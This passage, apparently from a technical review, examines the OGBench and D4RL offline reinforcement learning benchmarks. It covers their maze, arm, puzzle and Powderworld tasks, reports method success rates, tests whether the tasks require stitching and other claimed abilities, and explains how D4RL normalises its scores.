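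The medium and large mazes copy D4RL's layouts, and the giant maze is twice the size of the large one. The teleport maze is as big as the large one, but it contains black holes that send the robot to one of three white holes at random, one of which is a dead end. A method that learns from lucky outcomes, as GCIVL and HIQL do, will overestimate the value of entering a black hole.

AntSoccer takes place in either an open arena or the medium maze. The robot must walk to the ball and then steer it to a target, which requires controlling its legs and the ball together.

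In Cube, a six-jointed arm picks up blocks and puts them down. At each step the policy sets five numbers, three for the gripper's movement, one for its rotation and one for its opening. With one block, the task is a single pick-and-place. With more blocks, the goals include building a stack and moving several blocks around in a cycle, which requires the arm to clear a space first. The dataset contains only recordings of a script that repeatedly picks a random block and puts it in a random place or on top of another block.

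Scene tests whether the agent can perform actions in the right order. One button locks or unlocks the drawer, and the other the window. To put the block into a locked drawer, the arm has to press the drawer's button, open the drawer, place the block inside and close the drawer. The longest goal needs eight such actions.

Puzzle is the game Lights Out, played by a robot arm. Pressing a button flips its colour and the colours of its direct neighbours, and the goal is to reach a given pattern of colours. Pressing a button twice has no effect and the order of presses doesn't matter, so a solution is a set of buttons to press once each. The hardest patterns need 9 presses on the 3x3 board, 7 on the 4x4, 20 on the 4x5 and 24 on the 4x6, and each board has at least one test goal that needs its maximum. The maximum is lower on the 4x4 board than on the 3x3 because many 4x4 patterns cannot be reached,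 but Park and colleagues made sure that all the test goals can be reached.

The 4x6 board has 2^24 (16,777,216) patterns, but its dataset holds 5 million steps, so most patterns cannot appear in it. A policy that solves the board must therefore have learned how the buttons work in a way that extends to unseen patterns, which Park and colleagues call combinatorial generalisation. The 3x3 board has only 512 patterns.

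Powderworld is a drawing game and the only environment without a robot. The policy paints 4-by-4 squares of materials such as sand, which falls and piles up, and fire, which burns plants. The easy version has two materials, the medium version five and the hard version eight. The materials move partly at random. The dataset consists of random scribbles, but the test goals are orderly pictures. A picture counts as correct if few enough of its pixels differ from the goal, and a pixel that is off by one position still matches.

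### The recordings

For the mazes, Park and colleagues first trained a walking policy online with SAC and dense rewards, for 400,000 steps with the ant and 40 million with the humanoid. This policy walks in whatever direction it is given, and a second controller chooses directions that lead from one waypoint to the next. In PointMaze, a script moves the point without any training. All the recordings include random noise in the actions.

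The locomotion environments share three types of dataset:

- In *navigate* data, the robot walks through the whole maze to one random goal after another. A typical AntMaze recording lasts 1,000 steps.
- In *stitch* data, each recording covers at most four cells of the maze (200 steps for the ant). Reaching a distant goal can require joining up to eight of them. AntSoccer's stitch data consist of walks without the ball and dribbles that start next to it, so no recording shows the whole task.
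- In *explore* data, which exist only for AntMaze, the robot gets a new random direction every ten steps, with five times the usual noise. The paths lead nowhere in particular, but there are 5 million steps of them and they cover the maze well.

The arm tasks have two types of dataset. For *play* data, a script plans each movement in advance and adds noise that changes smoothly over time, so the movements look natural. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot fully reproduce such a script. For *noisy* data, the script chooses each action from the current state, and the noise is larger and independent at every step. The noise level varies between episodes, so some recordings are nearly clean and others are erratic.

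Park and colleagues trained GCIQL on versions of the noisy single-block data with different amounts of noise. Its success rate fell from 99% to 6% when the data had no noise. Perfect demonstrations probably leave out the slightly wrong positions that a learned policy soon reaches, so the critic has to extrapolate there. The result also suggests that people collecting data for a goal-conditioned method should prioritize variety over skill.

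Noisier data is not always easier to learn from. With one block, GCIQL scored 68% on the play data and 99% on the noisy data, but with two blocks it scored 40% on play and 23% on noisy.

Most of the environments also have a version marked "visual", in which the policy receives a 64-by-64 colour image and no joint angles or coordinates. For these versions, Park and colleagues coloured the maze floors so that an image shows where the robot is, and made the arm transparent so that it does not hide the blocks. PointMaze and AntSoccer have no image version, and Powderworld has only images. OGBench has 85 datasets, counting every combination of environment, version, recording type and input.

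### Five goals and 750 episodes

Each environment version has five fixed pairs of start and goal states for testing. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026), which uses some of these tasks, describes the five for the single block. The arm has 200 steps to move the block to the left, to the front, to the back, or along one of two diagonals. The start and goal vary slightly between episodes so that a policy cannot succeed by replaying one sequence of movements.

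Park and colleagues run each trained policy 50 times on each of the five state-goal pairs. They do this after 800,000, 900,000 and 1 million training steps and average the three results, so the score for each seed is an average over 750 episodes. They use 8 seeds, except on image-based tasks, where they use 4 seeds and train for 500,000 steps.

### The first results

Park and colleagues produced the first OGBench scores with six methods, which they tuned by similar amounts. On two AntMaze datasets from D4RL, their versions mostly matched or beat earlier published results. For example, their version of CRL reached 79% on antmaze-large-diverse, compared with 54% in earlier results. The table shows a selection of the final success rates, which they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

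| Dataset | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-giant-navigate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 27 | 46 |
| antmaze-large-navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| antmaze-large-stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| antmaze-large-explore | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| antmaze-teleport-navigate | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
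| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | 8 | 24 | 27 | 21 | 60 | 89 |
| humanoidmaze-giant-navigate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| antsoccer-arena-navigate | 5 | 47 | 50 | 8 | 23 | 58 |
| cube-single-play | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| cube-double-play | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| cube-triple-play | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| scene-play | 5 | 42 | 51 | 5 | 19 | 38 |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
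| puzzle-4x4-play | 0 | 13 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| powderworld-medium-play | 1 | 50 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 22 |

Excluding the teleport and explore datasets, HIQL has the highest score on all twelve state-based datasets for AntMaze and HumanoidMaze. Its advantage is largest over long distances. On antmaze-giant-navigate it reached 65%, while GCIVL, which learns the same kind of value function, scored 0. The two used somewhat different settings, but the main difference is that HIQL's policy aims for a subgoal 25 steps away, where the values of neighbouring states still differ clearly. Park and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, that each of HIQL's two policies has a simpler task to learn and so generalises better to new situations.

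On the state-based arm tasks, GCIQL has the best score on every play dataset except those with three or four blocks, where no method scored above 4%. Its lead is largest on the 3x3 puzzle, where it scores 95% and the next best method, HIQL, scores 12%. In the mazes, CRL usually beats GCIQL, even though CRL only estimates how well the behaviour policy reaches a goal and GCIQL aims for the best possible policy. Park and colleagues leave the reason open.

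QRL, which treats values as distances, scores highest in PointMaze but does badly on the arm tasks. GCIVL scores highest on all three versions of Powderworld. GCBC, the cloning method, scores near 0 on most of the arm tasks and most of the harder mazes.

The methods rank differently again on the special datasets. When Park and colleagues replaced the navigate data for the large AntMaze with stitch data, CRL fell from 83% to 11% and QRL from 75% to 18%, but HIQL fell only from 91% to 67%. In the teleport maze, which is the same size as the large one, HIQL dropped to 42% and CRL came first with 53%. CRL averages over the outcomes recorded in the data, which probably keeps it from overrating a lucky teleport.

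The ranking of methods also changes when the policy works from images. On the 3x3 puzzle, GCIQL's score fell from 95% to 1%, while HIQL's rose from 12% to 73%. HIQL's score on the single block also rose, from 15% to 89%. Park and colleagues suspect that HIQL's subgoal encoding is responsible, since in the image-based tasks they also trained it with the signal from the low-level policy. In the image-based AntMaze, CRL leads on all four navigate datasets.

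An average success rate of 20% over a task's five goals can mean that a method sometimes reaches every goal, or that it reliably reaches one and rarely or never reaches the others. GCIQL's 14% on the 4x5 puzzle comes from 71% on the first goal and 0 on the other four. On the image-based task with three blocks, HIQL's 21% comes almost entirely from the first goal, moving one block, which it reached in 98% of attempts.

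On 16 of the 85 datasets, no method scored above 5%. These include the giant AntMaze and HumanoidMaze with stitch data, the play data for three and four blocks, the hard version of Powderworld, and all six image-based HumanoidMaze datasets, where no method scored above 1%. The scores on those six may be low partly because the baselines received only one image at a time, which does not show how fast the body is moving. Park and colleagues expect that several consecutive images would help.

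### The single-task variants

Most offline algorithms, including FQL, ReBRAC and ordinary IQL, maximise a reward and take no goal as input. Park and colleagues added single-task variants of OGBench for these algorithms, first used in their 2025 paper on FQL. Each variant fixes one of the five test goals and labels every step of the original recordings with a reward for that goal. The 82 datasets outside Powderworld give 410 such tasks.

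The reward at each step is minus the number of unfinished subtasks. Reaching a location is one subtask, so in the mazes and AntSoccer the reward is −1 before arrival and 0 on arrival. In the arm tasks, it ranges from minus the number of subtasks to 0. Each button in Puzzle is a subtask, so a 4x6 board with ten buttons in the wrong colour gives a reward of −10. Park and colleagues call this reward semi-sparse.

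A partial reward of this kind can fall after a correct move. Suppose a 3x3 board needs two presses, one on a corner and one in the centre. Four buttons are the wrong colour, so the reward is −4. Pressing the corner first leaves five buttons wrong and lowers the reward to −5, although the press was correct, while pressing the centre first leaves three wrong and raises it to −3. The policy therefore needs a critic that accounts for rewards beyond the next step. *Q-Flow* (2026) also tests "sparse" versions of some tasks, which give no credit for partial progress.

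Relabelling assigns a goal that the recorded robot was not trying to reach, so a recording continues after the robot passes through it. OGBench's online documentation therefore distinguishes two markers. "Terminals" shows where a recording stops. "Masks" shows where the task is complete, and only there should the critic's target consist of the reward alone. If a programmer confuses the two, the last step of every unsuccessful maze recording gets a target of −1. That is close to the best possible value, so the critic would learn that the goal is one step away from wherever a recording stopped.

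Version 1.2.0 of the software also changed the simulator's reward to depend on the state before the action instead of the state after it. This matches the rewards in the datasets. According to the documentation, the effect on scores should be negligible, and a switch restores the old behaviour.

One of the five tasks in each environment is the default. It is task 1 in the three maze environments, task 4 in AntSoccer and on the two smaller puzzle boards, and task 2 in Cube, in Scene and on the two larger puzzle boards. In the two-block version of Cube, the default task requires moving both blocks. Researchers can report only the default tasks to save computing time, or choose hyperparameters on them and keep the other four tasks in each environment for testing.

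### The usual 50 or 55 tasks

For the first experiments, Park and colleagues picked 50 state-based tasks, five from each of ten datasets. They added only five image-based tasks, one from each of five arm environments, because training from images takes a lot of compute. These 55 tasks cover 15 of the 82 datasets.

For each state-based dataset, the table gives the success rates of four of the ten methods in that comparison, averaged over the dataset's five tasks. The last column shows the best goal-conditioned result from the original benchmark, for the same recordings and five goals.

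| Dataset | BC | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL | Best goal-conditioned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| antmaze-large-navigate | 11 | 53 | 81 | 79 | 91 (HIQL) |
| antmaze-giant-navigate | 0 | 4 | 26 | 9 | 65 (HIQL) |
| humanoidmaze-medium-navigate | 2 | 33 | 22 | 58 | 89 (HIQL) |
| humanoidmaze-large-navigate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 49 (HIQL) |
| antsoccer-arena-navigate | 1 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 58 (HIQL) |
| cube-single-play | 5 | 83 | 91 | 96 | 68 (GCIQL) |
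| cube-double-play | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29 | 40 (GCIQL) |
| scene-play | 5 | 28 | 41 | 56 | 51 (GCIQL) |
| puzzle-3x3-play | 2 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 95 (GCIQL) |
| puzzle-4x4-play | 0 | 7 | 14 | 17 | 26 (GCIQL) |

FQL averages 43.8% over the 50 tasks, ReBRAC 31.0%, IQL 23.4% and behavioral cloning 2.9%. ReBRAC beats FQL in the giant AntMaze, and so do IFQL and IDQL on the 4x4 puzzle. Those two methods sample several actions and keep the one with the highest critic value.

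The last column is surprising. On the 3x3 puzzle, the goal-conditioned method GCIQL reached 95% and the single-task method FQL 30%, even though a single-task method receives a reward and may train a separate policy for each goal, while a goal-conditioned method must serve all goals with one policy. Goal-conditioned methods probably do better here because they can treat any recorded state as a goal, so every recording shows them how to reach something, whereas a single-task method learns from one goal, which random button presses seldom produce. In the mazes, HIQL's subgoals probably explain much of the gap. The two experiments also used different network and batch sizes, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 65 points is too large to attribute to that alone. Single-task and goal-conditioned scores on the same dataset therefore measure performance on different problems.

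The selection quickly became a convention. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same 55 tasks and the FQL paper's 18 D4RL tasks. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) calls the ten datasets the standard tasks and adds two more groups. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (October 2026) still reports on the same 50 tasks. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) uses only the default task of each environment for its analysis.

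By 2026, many papers used OGBench only in this form, without goal-conditioned learning. Researchers who study goal-conditioned learning still use the original form. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) evaluates on goal-conditioned locomotion and arm tasks, and *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists results for 13 methods on each of the five goals. OGBench's maintainers have also released much larger datasets for some environments, with 100 million steps each.

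The 50 tasks leave out most of what Park and colleagues designed to isolate particular abilities. All ten datasets are of the navigate or play type, so stitch, explore and noisy data are missing, and none uses the teleport maze. The hardest versions of most tasks are also missing, such as the giant HumanoidMaze, three or four blocks, and the two larger puzzle boards. Park and colleagues argue that navigate and play data still demand a lot of stitching, because the robot was pursuing random goals when the data was recorded. But all ten environments are deterministic, so a high average on this set doesn't show that a method can handle randomness in the environment.

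In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) test an updated ReBRAC with a more flexible policy network. It averages 74.8% on the usual 50 tasks. They also ran it on all 47 state-based datasets, 235 tasks in total, and know of no earlier paper that had done so. They could not rank the methods over all 235 tasks because none of the methods they compare against has results for the full set.

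## Do the tasks require the abilities they are meant to test?

Both suites name the abilities their tasks are meant to test, such as stitching, tracing sparse rewards or coping with randomness. If a task does require an ability, a method without it should do badly. Researchers can check this with methods that lack certain abilities by design. Behavioural cloning doesn't estimate value. A Monte Carlo critic learns values only from what followed in each recording, without bootstrapping, so it has no direct way to combine recordings. If one of these methods scores well, the task doesn't need the missing ability, or at least not always.

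### What stitching means

In D4RL's example of stitching, an agent must get from A to C using recordings that go only from A to B or from B to C. Fu and colleagues distinguish joining such recordings from generalising beyond the data.

Bootstrapping makes it possible to join the recordings from A to B with those from B to C. If each leg takes two steps, reaching C gives a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9, then the recordings from B to C give B a value of 0.9. Q-learning carries that value back along the recordings from A to B, giving A a value of 0.729. A Monte Carlo critic gives A a value of 0, because no recording that passed through A reached C. A goal-conditioned cloning policy is never trained on the input "at A, with goal C", so its action there is unreliable.

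Researchers also use "stitching" more loosely. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) separates three abilities that go by that name: finding a good route that is rare in the data, improving a policy repeatedly beyond the one that made the recordings, and connecting states that never occur in the same recording. The paper studies only the last, and defines it as a gap between two success rates. The first rate uses starts and goals from the same recording, while the second uses starts and goals from a single policy that blends all the policies behind the data. The blended policy can begin a trip like one of them and finish it like another. In the paper's five-state example, no recording goes from state 2 to state 4, but the blended policy sometimes does. Collecting more recordings from the original policies doesn't help, because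 none of them ever makes that trip.

Park and colleagues use the term "goal stitching" for connecting unconnected states, whereas ordinary stitching improves on mediocre recordings. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) illustrates ordinary stitching on a four-by-four grid. The agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, moving only up or right, and some cells carry rewards or penalties. The data contain two mediocre paths, and the best path combines the good stretches of each. Because the start and goal occur together in the data, a policy can reach the goal by copying, but it can't collect the best return that way. Bootstrapping alone doesn't guarantee the best return either. An algorithm that always looks three steps ahead along a recording counts a later penalty against a good first move, although the agent could have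 left the path before reaching the penalty.

Both abilities depend on the network generalising, despite the contrast that Fu and colleagues draw. In a table of discrete states, two recordings can meet at the same B. A walking robot with many joint angles practically never returns to an identical state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path seldom does. When paths don't cross, value passes from one recording to another only if the network gives similar values to similar states. They therefore distinguish *exact* stitching, where two recordings share a waypoint, from *generalised* stitching, where they don't and the network has to connect them.

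### D4RL's AntMaze

Fu and colleagues introduced AntMaze to test stitching with a robot that is hard to control. Ghugare and colleagues examined D4RL's maze data and found that most of the start and goal pairs used in testing already occur together in the recordings, so a policy can succeed on them by copying, without stitching. This is true by design in the plain umaze dataset, because its start and goal are fixed.

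For a real test, the researchers recorded new data in the same mazes. Each data-collecting policy stayed in its own region, while the test trips ran between regions. Decision Transformer and RvS, which both imitate recorded actions conditioned on an outcome, performed poorly. RvS uses a plain feed-forward network. Training Decision Transformer on ten million steps instead of one million barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

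Changing the training examples helped more. Ghugare and colleagues grouped nearby states into clusters, picked another recording that passed close to the recorded goal, and used a later state from that recording as the new goal. This raised RvS's success on five of the six maze tasks. The new examples include combinations of state and goal that the original training lacked, so the improvement supports their diagnosis.

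Results from Park and colleagues support the same conclusion. In their experiments, goal-conditioned behavioral cloning (GCBC), which does not estimate values, reached the goal in 41% and 39% of attempts on D4RL's two antmaze-large datasets. They cite Ghugare and colleagues on this point, and their comparison of benchmarks lists D4RL's AntMaze as not testing stitching.

AntMaze still tests ordinary offline algorithms on credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a reward. The only reward comes at the end of a long walk, so this is hard even if one recording covers the whole walk. Park and colleagues call AntMaze "excellent" for comparing ordinary offline algorithms and object only to its use for goal-conditioned ones.

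Ordinary stitching could also still help, even though Ghugare and colleagues found that a start and a goal occur together in one recording. The ant was often heading somewhere else, so that recording may include a detour, which a method can cut out by combining recordings. HIQL's 87% on both antmaze-large datasets, twice GCBC's score, is consistent with this, but it could equally come from HIQL's better handling of long distances.

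### OGBench's stitch datasets

OGBench's stitch recordings are short, so a long trip requires several of them. If the stitch tasks test the ability to combine recordings, moving from navigate data to stitch data should lower the success rates of methods that can't do this, but not of those that can. The table gives success rates in percent from the original benchmark, first on navigate data and then on stitch data.

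| Environment | GCBC | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointmaze-medium | 9 → 23 | 29 → 0 | 79 → 74 |
| antmaze-medium | 29 → 45 | 95 → 53 | 96 → 94 |
| antmaze-large | 24 → 3 | 83 → 11 | 91 → 67 |
| humanoidmaze-medium | 8 → 29 | 60 → 36 | 89 → 88 |
| humanoidmaze-large | 1 → 6 | 24 → 4 | 49 → 28 |
| antsoccer-arena | 5 → 24 | 23 → 1 | 58 → 15 |
| visual-antmaze-medium | 11 → 67 | 94 → 69 | 93 → 87 |

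CRL's critic learns from what happened later in each recording, and its scores fall in every row. HIQL, which bootstraps, holds up much better in the mazes. Park and colleagues conclude that methods that estimate the best policy's values stitch better than methods that improve on the behaviour policy once.

GCBC's scores don't fit this account. GCBC has no mechanism for combining recordings, yet it scores higher on the stitch data than on the navigate data in 11 of the 20 environments that have both, and lower in only 3. In antsoccer-arena, no stitch recording shows the robot both fetching the ball and delivering it, but GCBC's 24% on that data is the best result of the six methods.

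The short stitch recordings are probably better training data for a cloning policy. In a navigate recording, the robot visits several random destinations, so when GCBC picks a later state as the goal, the recorded actions may reach it by a long detour. In a stitch recording, the robot heads for one nearby place. In a small maze, a network that has learned to walk directly to nearby goals may manage somewhat longer trips by generalisation alone. In antmaze-large that no longer works, and GCBC's score drops to 3%.

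The comparison also changes how training goals are chosen. Park and colleagues found that policies usually learn best when their training goals come only from later in the same recording, except on stitch and explore data. This holds even for Scene and Puzzle, whose test goals call for goal stitching. Policies trained this way still solve some of those goals, which Park and colleagues can explain only by the network's ability to generalise, an explanation they find unsatisfying.

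Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a simpler test, in which an agent on a small grid picks up boxes and carries them to target cells. Because the states are discrete, researchers can check exactly which ones the agent has visited before. The agents learned online, from 500 million steps, so the results are evidence about the algorithms and only indirectly about offline benchmarks.

In one version, the boxes always move from one quarter of a six-by-six board to an adjacent quarter in training, but must move to the diagonal quarter in the test. With one box, DQN, which bootstraps, solved the test almost perfectly, while CRL and another Monte Carlo method, C-learning, did far worse on the test than in training. With four boxes, DQN's test score was 0. This was partly because an agent that carries one box towards the final quarter too early creates an arrangement that never occurred in training,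 and it hasn't learned how to continue from there.

In another version, every state is familiar from training, but the combination of state and goal is new. During training some boxes already sit on their targets, and in the test none do. CRL did well on the test with four boxes even when training had required moving only three. With three boxes, one of them already in place during training, Monte Carlo and bootstrapping methods mostly had small gaps between training and test performance. Enlarging the critic narrowed those gaps for both types of method and had more effect than the choice between them.

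This result may not contradict that of Ghugare and colleagues, who gained nothing from a larger network. They enlarged a cloning policy trained on a fixed dataset, while Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged the critic of an agent that could collect as much data as it needed. The experiments suggest that a score on stitch data depends on how well the network generalises as well as on how the algorithm combines recordings. The box experiment also suggests a second explanation for the very low OGBench scores with three or four blocks. The policy may be able to combine parts of recordings but still fail because it soon produces an arrangement unlike any in the data.

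### How much is gained by improving a policy repeatedly?

Most offline algorithms alternate thousands of times between estimating the current policy's values and improving the policy. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) did each step only once in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*. They estimated the behaviour policy's values, then improved the policy while keeping it near the data. Because each of the critic's targets uses the recorded next action, extrapolation error can't build up from round to round.

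They tried three ways of making the single improvement, on 12 Gym-MuJoCo datasets and the 4 cloned Adroit datasets. On 10 of the 16, at least one of the three beat the best iterative result in the 2020 D4RL table. But that comparison is unreliable, because their plain behavior cloning run scored 93.6 on walker2d-medium-expert and the 2020 table lists 6.4. The data version or the implementation must have differed.

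A fairer comparison used one-step and iterative versions of the same code. The one-step version won or practically tied on all six medium and medium-expert datasets, for example scoring 83.3 against 54.2 on hopper-medium. The iterative version did better on random data, scoring 16.3 against 6.9 on halfcheetah-random.

These results could mean that the tasks don't need repeated policy improvement, or that the iterative algorithms of 2021 were too unstable to benefit from it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find that both are partly true. An iterative algorithm reuses the same data in every round and keeps optimising against its own estimation errors, which inflates its value estimates. When the behaviour policy is already fairly good and the data cover few alternative actions, one safe improvement step achieves most of the possible gain. Further steps help when the data cover many actions, as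 random data do. Most of the locomotion datasets therefore test how safely a method can take one improvement step away from the data.

The same pattern holds in AntMaze. On D4RL's two antmaze-large datasets, CRL, also a one-step method, beat GCIQL by 15 and 19 points. The weakness of the one-step approach is clear only on OGBench's stitch data, where CRL's scores drop sharply.

Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) give a reason why a critic for the behaviour policy can work so well. Their critic scores short sequences of actions, assuming that the behaviour policy takes over afterwards, and chooses among sequences proposed by a cloning policy that receives no information about the task. On OGBench this raised success from 3.0% to 38.6%. To choose well, the critic only has to rank the candidates correctly. A wrong assumption about the distant future does little harm if it shifts all the candidates'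 scores by a similar amount, and discounting shrinks any remaining difference. They compare their method with others that train without rewards, so we can't infer from the 38.6% how much repeated improvement could add when rewards are available.

Monte Carlo results on the arm tasks are harder to interpret. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* introduces DCRL and includes a Monte Carlo baseline that reached 98% on cube-single, ahead of IQL's 95%, so moving one block evidently doesn't require bootstrapping. With two blocks, IQL scored 64% and the Monte Carlo baseline 8%. This gap could mean that moving two blocks requires bootstrapping, but other results make that unclear. A method that bootstraps over several steps at a time scored only 10%, and CRL, which doesn't bootstrap, scored 35%.

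The giant HumanoidMaze is OGBench's longest task. With a billion recorded steps, the Monte Carlo baseline scored 79% and IQL scored 3%. The maze does test learning over long distances, as intended, but the Monte Carlo baseline did very well in that experiment with no explicit means of stitching.

### Cloning as a control

Cloning is the simplest control, and one form of it outperformed DCRL on pointmaze-large, one of OGBench's standard environments. The DCRL paper includes a cloning policy based on a flow model, like the one inside FQL. This policy reached 71%, against 50% for DCRL and 25% for plain cloning, and it beat DCRL on each of the five goals. The 46-point gap between the two kinds of cloning suggests that much of the difficulty in this dataset lies in representing varied behaviour, for instance when recordings pass through the same junction on the way to different places, and that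 estimating values well matters less.

QRL scored 7% on pointmaze-large in the same table, but Park and colleagues had reported 86% on the navigate version. The other methods common to both tables have similar scores, with 25% and 29% for plain cloning and 34% in both for IQL, so something in the newer QRL run probably differs. At 86%, QRL, a value-based method, would beat the flow policy. Cloning can therefore beat a strong new method in PointMaze, but it hasn't been shown to be the best approach there.

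Cloning does poorly on the other nine state-based environments in that comparison, as expected from their labels. The flow policy averaged 11% on them, while DCRL averaged 70%. The flow policy scored 3% and 1% on the two puzzles and 4% on the environment with two blocks. Random button presses in the puzzles are seldom useful, so a method has to evaluate them before it can exploit them.

The DCRL paper also tested more directly how much combining recordings helps. DCRL trains its critic with two objectives. One teaches it distances along individual recordings, and the other passes values between recordings to find shorter routes. Without the second objective, the average score over ten state-based environments fell from 68% to 45%. The drop may overstate the benefit of combining recordings, because the second objective also trains the critic on distant goals, which the first seldom does.

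### One goal or five

A task can require the ability it is meant to test and still give a misleading score if the test covers too little of the task. D4RL's AntMaze, which has a single goal, shows how much this can matter for goal-conditioned methods. Park and colleagues compared their six methods' results on D4RL's antmaze-large with those on OGBench's antmaze-large-navigate, which has the same layout but five goals.

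| Method | D4RL diverse, one goal | D4RL play, one goal | OGBench navigate, five goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 64 | 58 | 16 |
| GCIQL | 64 | 55 | 34 |
| QRL | 37 | 38 | 75 |
| CRL | 79 | 74 | 83 |
| HIQL | 87 | 87 | 91 |

GCIQL leads QRL by 27 and 17 points when tested on one goal, as in D4RL, but QRL leads by 41 points when tested on five. Someone choosing between them by D4RL's test would therefore have rejected QRL, the better method.

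Park and colleagues attribute the different ranking on D4RL to its single goal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the recordings differ too. The DCRL paper lists results for each of OGBench's five goals in the large AntMaze, and QRL beats IQL on all of them, by 14 to 42 points, so using any one of those goals alone would not have reversed the order. Something about D4RL's own goal or its recordings must favour GCIQL, and Park and colleagues do note that D4RL's recordings are tailored to its one task.

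In other cases, the choice of goal can still reverse a ranking, even with the same data. On the fourth goal in that maze, CRL scored 92% and DCRL 24%. On the second, DCRL scored 83% and CRL 64%. In pointmaze-large, GCIVL reached the third goal every time and never reached the second. Researchers who report only the default task of each OGBench environment again test a single route in each maze, since the default there is the first of the five goals.

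### Randomness in the teleport mazes

The teleport mazes are meant to lower the scores of methods that mistake lucky outcomes for the result of good actions, and for some methods they do. QRL, which assumes a predictable environment, scores 86% on the large PointMaze but 4% on the teleport version. HIQL's score falls from 58% to 18%.

GCIVL is an exception to this pattern. It overrates lucky outcomes just as HIQL does, but it scores 45% in both PointMazes, and in AntMaze it scores higher in the teleport maze (39%) than in the large one (16%). The teleport maze must therefore be easier in some other respect, perhaps because the teleporters shorten some trips. A method's score in the teleport maze alone is weak evidence of how well it copes with randomness. The drop from the large maze is better evidence, but it also reflects the difference in layout.

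### The data's share of the score

A method's score on a task depends on the recordings it learns from as well as on the task itself. In the noise experiment on OGBench's single-block task, noise-free recordings cut GCIQL's success rate from 99% to 6%, although the arm, the goals and the algorithm stayed the same. This drop is larger than the spread among all six methods on that task's standard play data, where scores range from 5% to 68%.

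A failure on a task has at least two possible causes. The algorithm may lack the ability being tested, or the data may not contain the information it needs. To tell these apart, researchers can keep the algorithm fixed and vary the dataset, which OGBench's published scripts make possible. D4RL allows a coarser version of this experiment because it includes several datasets for each robot.

### Which labels hold

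D4RL's AntMaze tasks do have sparse rewards, but they mostly don't test stitching, at least in the sense of reaching goals that no recorded trajectory reaches from the same start. The Kitchen tasks are also doubtful tests of stitching because behavioural cloning has matched or beaten value-based methods there, although Park and colleagues list them as testing it. The locomotion datasets do contain mediocre behaviour, but beating it usually takes only one careful step of policy improvement.

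OGBench's labels are more accurate than D4RL's. Cloning fails on most of the arm tasks, so they do require a method to evaluate actions, and moving two or more blocks requires more than a single recording shows. The stitch label is accurate for the large mazes but doubtful for the medium mazes and AntSoccer, because plain cloning (GCBC) improves there when the recordings get shorter. Researchers who claim that a new method stitches well should therefore report both its scores and GCBC's on the navigate and stitch datasets.

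## The normalised score and the success rate

Readers need to know what the scores measure to compare two methods, or one method on two datasets. D4RL rescales the return, whose units differ from task to task. OGBench measures how often the policy reaches its goal.

### D4RL's formula

Fu and colleagues compute

normalised score = 100 × (score − random) / (expert − random).

Here "score" is the average return of the policy under test, and "random" is the average return, over 100 episodes, of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random. "Expert" is the average return of a reference that Fu and colleagues chose separately for each domain.

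For HalfCheetah, the random return is −280 and the expert return is 12,135. CQL's policy, trained on halfcheetah-medium, had a return of 5,232. Its score is 100 × (5,232 + 280) / (12,135 + 280) = 44.4, which means its return was 44.4% of the way from the random return to the expert return.

A policy that does worse than random actions scores below 0. Offline SAC earned a return of about −809 on the same dataset, which converts to −4.3. A score of 0 also differs from the level of D4RL's "random" datasets, because they come from an untrained network, whose actions are not uniformly random. Behavioural cloning on hopper-random earned a return of 299, a score of 9.8, without learning anything useful.

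D4RL's formula needs two reference scores because dividing by the random agent's score alone can put normalised scores on very different scales. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which proposed Atari games as a test for general learning agents, gives two examples. In Freeway, the random agent scores close to 0, so learning agents with 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning agent got above 1. Adding a constant to every score in a game also changes the ratio, but the constant cancels out in D4RL's formula.

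Within one task, the formula never changes the order of the methods, because it shifts and scales all their returns by the same amounts. The distortions appear when someone compares or averages scores across tasks.

### What stands at 100

Each domain uses a different kind of reference for a score of 100. The returns marked ≈ in the table are calculated from the raw and normalised results that Fu and colleagues reported for the same runs.

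| Task | Reference at 100 | Return at 0 | Return at 100 | Ten points equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-large | the scripted controller that made the data | ≈7 | ≈274 | ≈27 steps at the goal |
| AntMaze | estimated maximum | 0 | 1 | 10 more successes in 100 episodes |
| HalfCheetah | a SAC agent trained online | −280 | 12,135 | 1,242 |
| Hopper | a SAC agent trained online | −20 | 3,234 | 325 |
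| Walker2d | a SAC agent trained online | 2 | 4,592 | 459 |
| Adroit hammer | an imitation policy, fine-tuned with reinforcement learning | ≈−275 | ≈12,800 | ≈1,300 |
| FrankaKitchen | estimated maximum | 0 | 4 | 0.4 of a subtask |
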